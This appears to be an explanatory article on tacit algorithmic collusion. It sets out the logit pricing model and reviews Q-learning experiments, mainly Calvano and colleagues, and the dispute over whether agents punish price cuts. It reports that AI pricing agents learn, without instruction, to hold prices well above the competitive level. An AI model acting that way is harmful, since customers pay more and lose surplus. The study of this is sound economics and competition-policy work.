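# Tacit collusion among reinforcement-learning and language-model pricing agents

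## What is tacit collusion, and how is it measured in a simulated market?

Many firms let software set their prices. A survey cited in *Algorithmic Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) found that in 2015 more than a third of the sellers of some 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon had already automated their pricing. Older pricing programs follow fixed rules. Newer ones learn by trial and error which prices are profitable, or run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. Researchers have put these newer programs into simulated markets and told each one only to earn profit. Prices often settled well above the level that competition would produce, though nobody had told the programs to collude and they could not exchange messages.

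Tacit collusion is economists' term for rivals keeping prices high without an agreement. Whether the term fits these experiments is disputed, and the dispute is hard to follow without some pricing economics.

### Collusion and high prices

In explicit collusion, competitors communicate and agree on what to charge. A cartel whose members meet to fix a price list is the plain case. Tacit collusion can have the same effect on prices with no contact at all. As Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a study for the European Commission, explain it, firms that meet in the same market again and again may each hold a high price because each expects the others to retaliate if it cuts. (The law mostly pursues the agreement, so tacit collusion is generally lawful.)

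A high price alone does not show collusion. Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, gives the example of firms that lobby the government for a price floor. Their prices are above the competitive level, but not because any firm fears how its rivals would respond to a price cut. He therefore defines collusion by the conduct that keeps prices high, and says that firms collude when they "use strategies that embody a reward–punishment scheme". Under such a scheme, prices stay high because rivals reward a firm that keeps its price high by later charging high prices themselves, and punish a price cut by later charging low ones.

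The best-known of the experiments, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), uses this strict definition for a practical reason. A program might charge a high price simply because it has failed to discover that a lower one would earn more. Its owner would probably replace it before long, so a competition authority would have little to worry about. But if a lower price really would not earn more, the owner has no reason to replace the program.

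Other researchers define collusion more broadly. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, reports the definition used in the main language-model experiments, in which algorithmic collusion means prices or profits above the competitive level that learning algorithms produce without a human having designed them to. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) uses the term in much the same way. This definition also has arguments in its favor. Customers pay the same high price whatever its cause, and a test for punishment alone would miss the "naive collusion" described in *Learning to Charge More* (2025), in which prices are high without any punishment.

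Much of the apparent disagreement in this field comes from using "collusion" in both a broad and a strict sense. A *supracompetitive price* is any price above the competitive one, whatever the cause. *Algorithmic collusion*, in the broad sense, is a supracompetitive outcome that algorithms learned and nobody designed. *Tacit collusion*, in the strict sense, also requires a reward-punishment scheme.

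Neither definition requires intent, so both can apply to learning algorithms. People who collude tacitly must know what they are doing, as Calvano and colleagues note in their policy article, but an algorithm may arrive at the same conduct as an unplanned result of its learning.

### A market with two firms

Calvano and colleagues ran their algorithms in a small artificial market that much of the later work, including the experiments with language models, has borrowed. Two firms sell similar but not identical products. In each period, both firms set their prices simultaneously, and customers then buy from one firm, the other, or neither. Economists call the last choice the outside good.

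Give each product an attraction *v* that rises with its quality *a* and falls with its price *p*:

v = exp((a − p) / μ)

Quality is 2 for both firms. The parameter μ is 0.25 and governs how easily customers switch: the smaller it is, the more of them change sellers over a small difference in price. The outside good has quality 0 and no price, so its attraction is exp(0) = 1. With the number of customers set to one, firm 1 sells its share of the total attraction,

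q₁ = v₁ / (v₁ + v₂ + 1)

and, since a unit costs 1 to make, it earns a profit of

π₁ = (p₁ − 1) × q₁

This is the logit model of demand, which economists also use in empirical work on real industries.

What would a firm charge here if it looked only at today's profit? Suppose firm 1 raises its price slightly. It earns a little more on each unit and loses some customers, and in the logit model it loses them at the rate q₁(1 − q₁)/μ. The two effects cancel when its margin over cost satisfies

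p₁ − 1 = μ / (1 − q₁)

A price that solves this is the firm's best response to whatever the other firm charges. When both firms charge 1.473, each is at its best response, so neither can gain by changing its price alone. Each then sells 0.471 units, and the markup over cost is 0.25 / (1 − 0.471) = 0.473. This is the competitive price, called the Bertrand-Nash price in the literature, and each firm earns 0.223 at it. It is well above the cost of 1 because some customers prefer one product to the other, which gives each firm a little market power even without collusion.

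A single owner of both products loses nothing when a customer switches from product 1 to product 2, only when a customer leaves for the outside good. The margin therefore becomes μ / (1 − 2q), the price rises to the monopoly price of 1.925, and each product earns 0.337. Two independent firms would both like to reach this outcome.

When both firms charge 1.925, each can earn more by undercutting the other. If firm 2 stays at 1.925, firm 1's best response is about 1.66. Firm 1 then sells 0.622 units and earns 0.412 for the period, while firm 2's profit falls to 0.201. In a market that opened only once, both firms would therefore cut their prices until they reached 1.473.

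### What customers lose

The move from 1.473 to 1.925 is more than a transfer from buyers to sellers. In the logit model, consumer surplus (the value customers get from their purchases beyond what they pay) is

μ × ln(v₁ + v₂ + 1)

up to a constant that drops out of comparisons. At the competitive price it is 0.715 and at the monopoly price 0.327, so customers lose about 0.39 each period. The two firms together gain about 0.23. The remaining 0.16 goes to nobody. These figures are a calculation from the model's formulas, not measurements of anything, and they assume that no one profits from the outside good.

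The missing 0.16 comes from customers who stop buying. The share who choose the outside good rises from about 6 percent at the competitive price to 27 percent at the monopoly price. Many of those who leave value the product at more than the 1 it costs to make, so sales that would have benefited both sides don't happen. The outcome is therefore socially harmful even to someone who cares equally about the firms' owners and their customers.

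### What can stop a firm from cutting its price

Firms' incentives change when they compete repeatedly. Suppose each firm follows a grim-trigger strategy, charging 1.925 as long as both firms have always done so and 1.473 forever after either has cut its price. Whether this keeps the price at 1.925 depends on how much the firms care about future profits, which economists express with a discount factor δ between 0 and 1. A profit of 1 in the next period is worth δ today, a profit of 1 in two periods is worth δ², and so on.

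A firm that sticks to the high price earns 0.337 in every period, which is worth 0.337 / (1 − δ) in total. A firm that cuts earns 0.412 once and 0.223 in every later period, worth 0.412 + δ × 0.223 / (1 − δ). Setting the first at least as high as the second and rearranging gives the deterrence condition:

δ ≥ (one-period profit from cutting − monopoly profit) / (one-period profit from cutting − competitive profit)

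With four decimal places to limit rounding error, that is (0.4117 − 0.3375) / (0.4117 − 0.2229), or about 0.39. Calvano and colleagues give "about 40 percent" for the same threshold. Their standard experiments set δ at 0.95, far above it. At that value, keeping the monopoly price is worth about 6.75, compared with about 4.65 for cutting it.

The threshold depends on the market. In the textbook case described by Ivaldi and colleagues, two firms sell exactly the same product. A firm that cuts its price takes every customer and doubles its profit, so the threshold is 0.5. In the logit market, some customers prefer the more expensive product and keep buying it, so a price cut raises profit by only about a fifth. Collusion is harder with more firms, because each has a smaller share of the collusive profit to lose and more customers to win from rivals. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) uses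 a four-firm version of the logit market, with a competitive price of about 1.33 and a monopoly price of about 2.05. Applying the same calculation to those figures gives a threshold of about 0.56.

Tacit collusion in the strict sense requires firms to remember past prices, so that they can respond to a cut, and to give the future some weight (δ > 0). An agent with no memory, or with δ at zero, may still charge a high price, but for some other reason. Experimenters can therefore check for tacit collusion by switching off memory or foresight and seeing what happens to prices.

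Firms that pass the threshold can collude, but they won't necessarily do so. Charging 1.473 in every period is also an equilibrium of the repeated market at δ = 0.95, and so are many patterns in between. Ivaldi and colleagues concede that theory does little to predict which equilibrium an industry will reach, and this is a large part of why people run simulations.

### Harsh punishments and short ones

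Grim trigger is easy to analyze, but it works poorly for anyone who makes mistakes, because a single accidental price cut ends the high prices for good. Learning algorithms make such cuts constantly, because they try prices at random to learn what those prices earn.

The punishment need not last forever. At δ = 0.95, one period at the competitive price followed by a return to 1.925 is enough to deter a price cut. A firm that cuts its price gains 0.074 but gives up about 0.115 in the next period, worth 0.109 when discounted. Firms must be more patient for this short punishment to work than for grim trigger, with a discount factor of at least about 0.65 instead of 0.39.

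A stick-and-carrot strategy, which goes back to the economist Dilip Abreu, uses a short but severe punishment. In an extreme version for the logit market, both firms respond to any price cut by charging cost, 1.00, for one period and earning nothing. They then return to the monopoly price, but if either firm fails to charge 1.00, they repeat the punishment. Ivaldi and colleagues set two conditions for a punishment to work: the firm that cut its price must lose more than it gained, and the firms must find it in their interest to carry out the punishment once the cut has happened. Grim trigger easily meets the second condition, because charging 1.473 is already the best response to a rival who charges 1.473. The condition is harder to meet here, because a firm that is supposed to charge 1.00 could charge about 1.32 and earn 0.069 that period. Doing so would delay the return to monopoly profit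 by another period, which gives the firm a reason to charge 1.00. In this market, the two conditions give a threshold of about 0.22, so firms too impatient for grim trigger could sustain the monopoly price this way.

A brief drop in price followed by a recovery can be enough to make price cutting unprofitable, so evidence of punishment need not include a permanent price war. The same pattern might also come from a program that copies its rival's last price and then drifts back up, without deterring anyone from cutting prices. Looking at a price chart is not enough to tell the two apart.

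### Two scales for one market

Researchers usually report how far an outcome lies between competition and monopoly, and they do it on two different scales. The *profit gain*, which Calvano and colleagues use, compares profits:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The *price index* puts prices in the same places:

price index = (average price − competitive price) / (monopoly price − competitive price)

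Both measures are 0 at the competitive level and 1 at the monopoly level, but they differ everywhere else. The table covers four prices in the two-firm market, with both firms charging the same price. The figures are calculated from the formulas above.

| Price | Profit per firm | Consumer surplus | Profit gain | Price index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 (competitive) | 0.223 | 0.715 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.699 | 0.304 | 0.509 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
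| 1.925 (monopoly) | 0.337 | 0.327 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.350 | 0.223 | 0.100 | 0.00 | 1.94 |

When the price is halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices, the firms already earn 71 percent of the extra profit. Profit rises quickly at first and flattens out near the monopoly price, so a profit gain of 0.85 corresponds to a price of about 1.77 and a price index of only 0.65. Someone who compares a profit gain from one experiment with a price index from another will think the first market is more collusive when it may not be.

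The problem is worse in the last row, where a price of 2.35 has driven away so many customers that each firm earns only its competitive profit. The profit gain is zero, as it would be under competition, but customers have lost most of their surplus. Lee reports both scales for this reason and found a similar result in markets where all four sellers ran the same small OpenAI model. The firms captured none of the monopoly profit, even though prices had drifted above the monopoly level.

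A small profit gain may be due only to rounding. Calvano and colleagues let their algorithms choose from fifteen evenly spaced prices, none of which is the exact competitive price. If both firms settle on the nearest available price above it, the profit gain is already about 0.12.

Neither scale explains why the price is high. Two programs that never learned that a price cut would be profitable can have the same profit gain as two that each keep their price high because the other would retaliate against a cut. The two pairs may also look identical in ordinary play, or on path. They differ off path, in how a rival would respond to a cut that normally never happens. In a simulation, a researcher can force the cut and observe the response.

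## How do Q-learning agents come to charge more than the competitive price?

The best-known pricing experiments use Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989. Calvano and colleagues chose it partly because a few parameters fully describe the algorithm, and partly because it has the same basic architecture as the programs that beat the best human players at Go and chess. A Q-learning agent starts with no information about demand or its rival. It sets a price, observes its profit, and updates a table that estimates the long-run profit from each price in each situation.

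### The value table

The agent sorts the circumstances it can face into a finite number of states and chooses from a finite number of prices. It keeps a table with a row for each state and a column for each price. The entry Q(s, a) is an estimate of the total discounted profit the agent would earn if it charged price *a* in state *s* and priced as well as it could from then on. If all the entries were correct, the agent could just charge the price with the highest entry in the row for its current state.

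In these markets, the state is the past prices the agent remembers. If it remembers one period, one row of the Q-table might stand for the case where the agent charged 1.78 and its rival charged 1.66. Each row can have a different best price, so the agent can learn to charge a high price after its rival has charged one and a low price after its rival has cut its price. An agent without memory has only one row, so it can't choose its price based on what its rival charged before.

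After each period, the agent changes one entry, the one for the state it was in and the price it charged:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here π is the profit just earned, δ is the discount factor, and s′ is the agent's new state. The last term is the highest entry in the row for s′ across all prices a′. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves toward the new estimate in the square brackets.

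Suppose both firms have been charging the monopoly price, and the agent tries a price of 1.66. Its entry for this cut is 6.75, which is also what staying at the monopoly price forever is worth. The cut earns 0.41, more than the 0.337 the agent would have earned by keeping its price. But the highest entry in the row for the next state is only 5.5. With α at 0.15 and δ at 0.95, the new entry is

0.85 × 6.75 + 0.15 × (0.41 + 0.95 × 5.5) = 6.58

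The entry falls even though the cut raised profit that period, because the cut led to a state in which the agent has usually earned less. If the entry for the monopoly price is still 6.75, the agent will now rank it above the cut. The formula has no term for a rival or a threat, so if the rival tends to lower its price after a cut, this affects the update only by lowering the value of the next state.

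At a learning rate of 0.15, the starting value of an entry still has a weight of about 4 percent after twenty updates. A higher rate would shrink that weight faster, but one unusual period would then change the entry a lot, and new updates would overwrite more of what the agent had learned earlier.

### Exploration and the moving target

An agent that always charged the price with the highest entry would never find out that some other price was better. Q-learning agents therefore explore. In the version that Calvano and colleagues used, the agent picks a price completely at random with probability

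ε = exp(−βt)

and otherwise charges the price that currently looks best. At the start (t = 0) every choice is random, and the random choices become rarer as time passes. The parameter β sets how fast they fade. Exploration has to go on for a long time because the agent updates only one entry per period, and each entry needs many updates.

Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that for a single agent in a stable environment, the table converges to the correct values under fairly mild conditions, so the agent ends up with the best possible strategy. The proof requires that the same price in the same state always has the same chances of leading to each profit and each next state.

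A learning rival violates that requirement. The profit from charging 1.66 depends on what the rival charges now and later, and the rival's behavior changes as its own table changes. An entry that was accurate while the rival was pricing at random may be badly wrong once the rival has settled on a strategy. No theorem guarantees that two Q-learning agents will ever settle on strategies, or that either strategy will be a best response to the other if they do, so researchers have to simulate the market and check afterwards.

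### An early result without punishment

*Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model* (Waltman and Kaymak, 2008) simulated such a market twelve years before Calvano et al. published theirs. The firms chose quantities instead of prices, and the market price fell as total output rose, so producing less corresponds to charging more. With two firms, the one-shot equilibrium has a total output of 24 and a joint profit of 288, while a monopolist would produce 18 and earn 324.

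*Computational and Game-Theoretic Approaches for Modeling Bounded Rationality*, Waltman's 2011 thesis, reprints the results in full. After a million periods, two agents that remembered the previous period and took future profits into account produced 19.6 units on average and earned 318.0, a profit gain of about 0.83. Two agents with no memory had no way to punish each other, but at a learning rate of 0.5 they still produced 20.8 units and earned 314.7, a profit gain of about 0.74. With four or five firms, agents without memory held output down more than agents with memory did.

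Waltman and Kaymak traced this to how their agents explored. An agent often tried the option that looked worse when the two options' entries were close, but rarely did when the gap was large. They proved a result for two memoryless firms choosing between only two quantities, the equilibrium quantity and a lower one.

In their market, the equilibrium quantity is 12 per firm. Suppose the lower quantity is 10. Each firm earns 144 if both produce 12 and 160 if both produce 10. If only one produces 10, it earns 140 and the other earns 168. Once both firms have settled on 12, each estimates that producing 10 would earn it only about 4 less, so both will fairly often try 10 in the same period and learn that they can earn 160. Once both have settled on 10, each firm's estimate for 12 is still near the 144 it used to earn, about 16 less than it earns now. A single firm trying 12 can end the coordination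 on 10, but with a gap of 16 a firm hardly ever tries. If the parameter that governs experimentation is 2, both firms try the lower quantity together in about one period in 70, while one of them tries the higher quantity in only about one in 1,500. As experimentation fades, they spend nearly all their time at the lower quantity.

Each firm would earn 168 by producing 12 against a rival that stays at 10. Neither firm learns this reliably, so the high profits depend on a mistake. Waltman and Kaymak called the outcome collusive because they used the word for any joint profit above the one-shot equilibrium. Calvano and colleagues, in a discussion-paper version of their article revised in January 2019, interpreted it as a failure to learn. They argued that the problem would presumably fade as artificial intelligence improved if high prices came only from such failures, but would probably get worse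 if the agents had really learned to collude.

### The 2020 experiment

Calvano and colleagues designed their experiment to find out which of these was happening. They used the two-firm logit market, with a competitive price of 1.473 and a monopoly price of 1.925. Each agent chose from 15 evenly spaced prices, from about 1.43 to 1.97, and its state was the pair of prices the two firms had charged in the previous period. That gives 15 × 15 = 225 states and 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries in each agent's table.

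The researchers filled the starting table with the profits each price would earn against a rival that priced at random. These values are the same in every row, so at first the agents had no tendency to respond to past prices. The starting values also did not favor high prices. By the market's formulas, the highest entry is 6.3, at a price of about 1.58, while the entry for the price closest to the monopoly level is 4.4.

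They then varied the learning rate from 0.025 to 0.25 and β from nearly zero to 0.00002, with 100 values of each. At the highest β, where exploration fades fastest, random choice alone visits each entry only about four times, which they considered barely enough for decent learning. They ran 1,000 sessions for each combination. A session stopped when the best price in every row of both tables had not changed for 100,000 consecutive periods, or after a billion periods.

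Nearly all sessions settled, taking 850,000 periods on average around the middle of the grid. Much of that time goes to waiting for exploration to fade. With β at 0.00001, the formula implies that an agent still chooses at random 37 percent of the time after 100,000 periods. (The article gives 14 percent, which the formula reaches at about 200,000.) While one agent chooses at random this often, the other one's table can't settle.

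The average profit gain was between 70 and 90 percent everywhere on the grid. Prices were almost always above the competitive level but rarely as high as the monopoly level.

To see whether the agents were making mistakes, the researchers held one agent's final strategy fixed and calculated the other's best response to it. They looked most closely at a representative setting (α = 0.15, β = 0.000004) in which the average profit gain was 85 percent. In about half of those sessions, both agents were playing best responses on path. When they weren't, they usually came close, and the average loss from not playing the best response was 0.2 percent of discounted profit. The profit gain was almost the same whether or not both agents played best responses. In the two-quantity case above, by contrast, a firm could earn more right away by producing more.

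The agents did less well off path. Their strategies were almost never an equilibrium in all 225 states, though the average loss across states was still below 2 percent.

The agents' high prices also followed different patterns across sessions. In 28 percent of the sessions at the representative setting, both agents charged the same price in every period. In another 37 percent, each agent kept its price constant, but the two prices differed. In the remaining sessions they cycled, usually between two pairs of prices. When the cycles were longer, the agents earned lower profits and rarely played best responses. Since the two programs were identical, these differences must come from the random prices they tried while learning.

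### Forcing a price cut

Once a session had settled, Calvano and colleagues forced one agent to cut its price for a single period and then let it follow its table again. The other agent followed its own table throughout.

When both agents had been charging 1.78, the price they most often settled on, the other agent responded in the next period by cutting its own price about 13 percent, to roughly 1.54, whether the forced cut had been large or small. The agent that had been forced to cut charged slightly more than 1.54. Prices then climbed back, in most cases returning to their old level after five to seven periods.

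The cut was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases, typically costing the agent 2 to 4 percent of its discounted profits. By a rough calculation from the market's formulas, each firm earns about 0.32 per period at a price of 1.78, and the best one-period cut adds about 0.03. In the next period, with both prices near 1.55, the firm earns about 0.07 less than if it had kept its price. The first period of low prices therefore costs the firm more than twice what it gained from the cut, and several more periods of reduced profit follow.

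Calvano and colleagues found no grim-trigger strategies. Random price cuts during exploration would soon have triggered the permanent punishment such strategies prescribe. The strategies they found resemble stick-and-carrot strategies but are milder, since prices stay above 1.473 and return gradually to their earlier level.

Calvano and colleagues argue that the agents punish price cuts, rather than simply drifting back to their earlier prices. When the researchers forced one agent to cut its price from 1.78 to 1.74, both agents went to about 1.55 in the next period. If prices were returning mechanically to their resting point, there would be no obvious reason for them to fall further first. The settings with the harshest responses also tended to have the highest profits, with a correlation of 0.76 across the grid. Other researchers have since challenged the punishment interpretation, but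 the evidence is strong for the narrower claim that an agent usually loses money by cutting its price against these rivals.

### Taking away memory and foresight

Tacit collusion in the strict sense needs both memory and some concern for the future, so Calvano and colleagues removed each in turn.

Without memory, the agents' profit gain was only slightly larger than the 12 percent that can arise from rounding to the nearest available price. This result contrasts sharply with that of Waltman and Kaymak's memoryless firms, perhaps partly because the two studies used different methods of exploration. Calvano and colleagues' agents experimented at a rate that didn't depend on the gaps between table entries. Waltman and Kaymak reported that their simulated firms typically spent most of their time at the competitive outcome when the chance of experimenting was fixed.

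Reducing the discount factor to 0.35 also lowered profits, from over 80 percent of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels to 16 percent. Theory predicts such a fall, but profits began to drop well before the discount factor reached about 0.4, the threshold below which grim trigger can't sustain the monopoly price.

Below a discount factor of 0.35, however, the profit gain rose again slightly. Strict collusion can't explain this, because the threat of punishment can't deter an agent that ignores the future. Calvano and colleagues suggest that the discount factor also changes how fast the agents learn. At a discount factor of 0.95, an entry is about twenty times as large as one period's profit, so a single good or bad period hardly changes it. At zero, the entry reflects only recent one-period profits, so a few lucky periods can make a poor price look like the best one. They believe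 this explanation but did not test it. The small increase suggests that imperfect learning can raise prices a little even in their own experiment.

### Changing the market

Collusion might depend on the market being simple, with two identical firms and perfectly predictable demand. To test this, Calvano and colleagues changed one feature of the market at a time and kept the representative learning settings.

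| Market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two identical firms | 85% |
| Three firms | 64% |
| Four firms | 56% |
| One firm's unit cost reduced from 1 to 0.25 | 71% |
| Random demand, smaller shocks | 80% |
| Random demand, larger shocks | 70% |
| One firm entering and leaving at random | below 60% |
| Identical products | above 77% |
| 100 available prices instead of 15 | 70% |

Theory predicts less collusion with more firms, but part of the decline in the table comes from the algorithm. Each agent's Q-table grows from 3,375 entries with two firms to about 50,000 with three and more than 750,000 with four, while the amount of exploration stays the same. When the researchers gave three agents more time to explore and lowered the learning rate, the profit gain rose to nearly 75 percent. Better learning here led to higher prices and to best responses in more sessions.

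Unequal costs usually make collusion harder for people, who must agree on how to share the profits as well as on what prices to charge. The agents still charged high prices, but they divided the gains in favor of the less efficient firm. This reduced their joint profit, which would have been higher if the lower-cost firm had sold more.

Entry and exit weakened the case for collusion the most. One firm came and went, staying in or out of the market for an average of 1,000 or 10,000 periods at a time. Fewer than 10 percent of sessions ended with the agents playing best responses on path. The agents responded mildly to price cuts, and in a sizable share of cases cutting the price was profitable. Profits were still well above the competitive level, but the claim that the agents had learned to collude in the strict sense is much weaker here than it is for two permanent firms.

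Starting values also mattered somewhat. The profit gain stayed well above 70 percent with every starting table tested. It was highest when all entries started at the same large number and random exploration was turned off. Trying a price then lowered its entry below those of untried prices, so each agent worked through the alternatives systematically, and the two agents learned to collude almost perfectly.

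### Firms that take turns

All of these agents set their prices at the same time. In *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, Klein (2021) had agents take turns instead, arguing that real pricing programs are unlikely to update simultaneously. Each agent responds to its rival's current price, then keeps its own price fixed while the rival moves.

Klein's market is simpler than the logit market. The products are identical, production costs nothing, and firms in the main experiment choose from seven prices evenly spaced between 0 and 1. Joint profit is highest at a price of 0.5, where each firm earns 0.125 per period. As a competitive benchmark, Klein used an average profit of about 0.061, which firms would earn if they repeatedly undercut each other down to the lowest price and then started again from the top. This benchmark is more demanding than the profit from pricing at cost, which would be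 zero.

In 667 of Klein's 1,000 runs of 500,000 periods each, the agents earned more than the benchmark and each was playing a best response to the other. In 241 of those runs, they had reached the maximum joint profit. Klein then forced one agent in each of the 241 runs to cut its price. Prices spiraled down for a few periods before returning to 0.5, and the agent that cut its price lost money overall. Prices jumped back suddenly in each run, but the average across runs rises gradually because the jumps came at different times.

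The result changed when Klein allowed 25 prices. The agents almost never reached an equilibrium, in which neither firm could gain by changing its behavior. Most runs ended in cycles in which the firms undercut each other step by step until one of them jumped back to a high price. The same agent always made the jump, and the other benefited without bearing the cost. Prices were still supracompetitive, and average profits remained above the benchmark. Klein's study therefore gives broader support to the finding that Q-learning raises prices than to the claim that the agents collude in the strict sense.

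### The time it takes

A firm that changed its price every five minutes would take about eight years to get through 850,000 periods, and one that changed it daily would take more than 2,000 years. *Artificial Collusion*, a critical study of Q-learning in pricing, concludes that the algorithm can learn collusive equilibria "only on timescales irrelevant to the firm's objective". With a discount factor of 0.95, a profit 100 periods away counts for about 0.6 percent of the same profit today, so gains that arrive after hundreds of thousands of periods add practically nothing to the discounted profit the agent is maximizing.

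Calvano and colleagues reply that profits begin to rise long before the agents settle. Exploration also keeps early profits high without any learning, because random prices are on average above the competitive level. To separate the two effects, they compared the agents' profits with what the agents would earn if they priced randomly just as often and charged the competitive price the rest of the time. Profits rose above this baseline very early, modestly at first and then by increasing amounts.

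This partly answers the objection, because customers can pay more well before the 850,000 periods of learning are over. But the early gains are small, and a firm would have to tolerate a lot of random pricing to reach the larger ones.

A firm could avoid some of that cost by training its program in a simulation, where a whole session takes a few seconds of computing time. But agents learn to coordinate with one particular rival, and Calvano and colleagues found that most of this coordination was lost when they paired an agent with a new one. They also note that millions of interactions can take place within days in financial markets, although their model of demand would need changes to apply there. Q-learning is also slow because it updates one entry at a time, even when neighboring prices have nearly the same value. Algorithms that update many related entries at once could learn much faster.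 Calvano and colleagues left the time scale as an open question and proposed studying it with faster algorithms.

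## Do Q-learning agents really punish price cuts?

When a researcher forces a Q-learning agent to cut its price, its rival usually cuts too, and the first agent earns less profit than if it had left its price alone. Critics of the punishment interpretation reproduce this pattern but dispute that these price wars are why the agents keep their prices high. For that to be true, cutting must leave any agent worse off, including one that plans what to do after the cut.

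### The case for punishment

Besides the losses from forced cuts, Calvano and colleagues cite two findings as evidence of punishment. Harsh responses correlate with high profits (0.76), and prices fall further after a small cut. They think a drift back to the old price level would not explain that further fall.

The agent that made the cut also lowers its price as soon as it is free to choose again, although its rival's last price was still high. This makes sense if it expects the rival to charge about 1.54 next, since the market's formulas give about 1.50 as the most profitable reply. Calvano and colleagues infer that the agent has learned to anticipate the punishment. Five-period cuts led to a similar pattern, and with three firms the price wars were longer and generally harsher.

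Calvano and colleagues also traced where the agents' final strategies lead from each of the 225 possible pairs of past prices. In 92 percent of sessions, the agents returned to their usual prices from all 225. The researchers took this as a sign that the cooperation was robust enough to withstand the accidental price cuts that exploration causes.

*Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025), which studies a simpler market, also finds that Q-learning agents learn to punish price cuts. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) builds on this reading and proposes a remedy that targets the threat of punishment. Such a remedy may have no effect if that threat isn't what keeps prices high.

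### Price rises start price wars too

Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, observed that aggressive price wars also follow when an agent raises its price. This is odd for a punishment, because a rival has no reason to deter a price increase that benefits it. By the market's formulas, a firm that raises its price from 1.78 to 1.925 while its rival stays at 1.78 reduces its own profit from 0.323 to 0.262 and increases its rival's from 0.323 to 0.395. Epivent and Lambin also report that agents may settle on outcomes worse for them than ordinary competition and punish departures from those outcomes. In a conference abstract, Lambin argues that simultaneous learning causes the high prices and that the apparent reward-punishment schemes are spurious.

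Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, found the same response in a much larger set of tests. They trained 1,024 pairs of agents in the standard two-firm market for 2 million periods each, then switched off learning and exploration so that every agent followed its finished table. When they forced one agent to raise its price to the monopoly level, the other cut its price in 960 pairs, from its usual 1.78 to about 1.51. Prices then recovered much as they do after a forced price cut.

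The result does not rule out punishment. Epivent and Lambin accept that, in a theoretical equilibrium, firms can answer every departure from their usual prices with a price war. But according to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, Epivent and Lambin also note that documented collusion among people shows no such behavior.

### A market with only two prices

*Artificial Collusion* analyzes a market small enough that every strategy can be listed. Each firm can charge only 1.473 or 1.925. With one period of memory, this gives four states, 16 strategies per firm and 256 pairs of strategies. In three of these pairs, neither firm can gain by changing its strategy once exploration has nearly ended: both always charge the low price, both use grim trigger, or both use win-stay, lose-shift.

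A firm that plays win-stay, lose-shift charges the high price if both firms charged the same price in the last period, and the low price otherwise. If both firms play it and one cuts its price, both charge the low price in the next period and then return to the high price. The cut raises the firm's profit by 0.030 at first but lowers it by 0.115 in the next period, so it is unprofitable at a discount factor of 0.95. The most successful agents in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* also learned this strategy.

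In 1,000 simulations, 41 percent of the pairs reached win-stay, lose-shift, 2.4 percent reached grim trigger, and 3.6 percent settled on permanent low prices. The remaining 53 percent reached no equilibrium. Agents that had learned neither of the punishing equilibria produced a substantial share of the high prices. *Artificial Collusion* concludes that Q-learning does not systematically learn to collude.

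How many pairs learned to punish depended heavily on how slowly exploration faded. An agent gains little by rewarding or punishing a rival that still prices largely at random, and win-stay, lose-shift becomes an equilibrium only once the chance of a random price falls below 29 percent. When exploration faded 100 times more slowly than in the main simulations, 55 percent of pairs reached one of the two punishing equilibria, compared with 46 percent at the original speed in the same series of runs. When it faded 100 times faster, only 1 percent did. So Q-learning agents can learn real punishment, at least in this small market.

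With 15 prices, the number of strategy pairs has 530 digits, so nobody can list the equilibria by checking every pair. Calvano and colleagues relied largely on the price pattern after a forced cut, in which the rival also cuts, prices recover and the forced cut loses money. *Artificial Collusion* objects that strategies that are neither equilibria nor reward-punishment schemes can produce the same pattern. To establish that the agents collude, a researcher would have to check every way one agent could depart from its strategy.

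### Prices that return from anywhere

Once two agents follow fixed tables, their last prices determine their next ones. There are only 225 states, so their prices must eventually either stay constant or repeat in a cycle. This constant or repeating pattern is called an attractor. In 914 of their 1,024 pairs of agents (89 percent), Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found a single attractor to which all 225 states led. Prices in these pairs return to the attractor after any forced change, whether a cut or a rise, so their recovery after a cut is not evidence that the agents are responding to the cut as such.

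They also filled 1,024 pairs of Q-tables with random numbers and forced price cuts on those. The random pairs returned exactly to their earlier prices in 70 percent of trials, compared with 99 percent for trained pairs. The random pairs took 14 periods on average instead of 5, and the prices they returned to were less often high. Training makes the return faster and more reliable, but pairs often return without any learning.

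This is essentially what Calvano and colleagues reported in 2020, when all 225 states led back to the usual prices in 92 percent of their sessions. They interpreted this as robust cooperation, while Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute it to the system having only one attractor. Their finding removes an argument that the agents punish price cuts, but it isn't evidence that they don't, because a single attractor is compatible with punishment. In the two-price market, for example, win-stay, lose-shift also brings both firms back to the high price within two periods, whatever they charged before, and it deters price cuts.

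Punishment would explain the extra fall in prices after a small cut, but the way the agents learn might also explain it. A Q-table can prescribe very different prices for neighboring states, so prices may jump anywhere on their way back. The agents also gathered much of their experience of unusual states early in training, when their rivals were still pricing mostly at random, and the best price against a random rival is about 1.58. An agent that falls back on roughly this price in unfamiliar states would drop to about the same level after a large cut, a small cut or a rise, which is roughly what the agents do. This is a conjecture, and testing it would require changing what the agents experience early in training.

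Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also looked for other signs of punishment in the tables. To check that a table of this size can hold a punishment rule, they wrote two by hand. Under the first, the agent charges the competitive price whenever the rival's last price was below a threshold. The second is a grim trigger, in which the agent's own low price records that a punishment is under way. Both worked as intended against a scripted rival that undercut for five periods. The hand-written tables have clear bands of high and low prices, while the learned ones look scattered. The learned responses were also only weakly correlated with the best reply for a single period (an average rank correlation of 0.18), but this is weak evidence, because punishing a rival often means charging something other than that reply.

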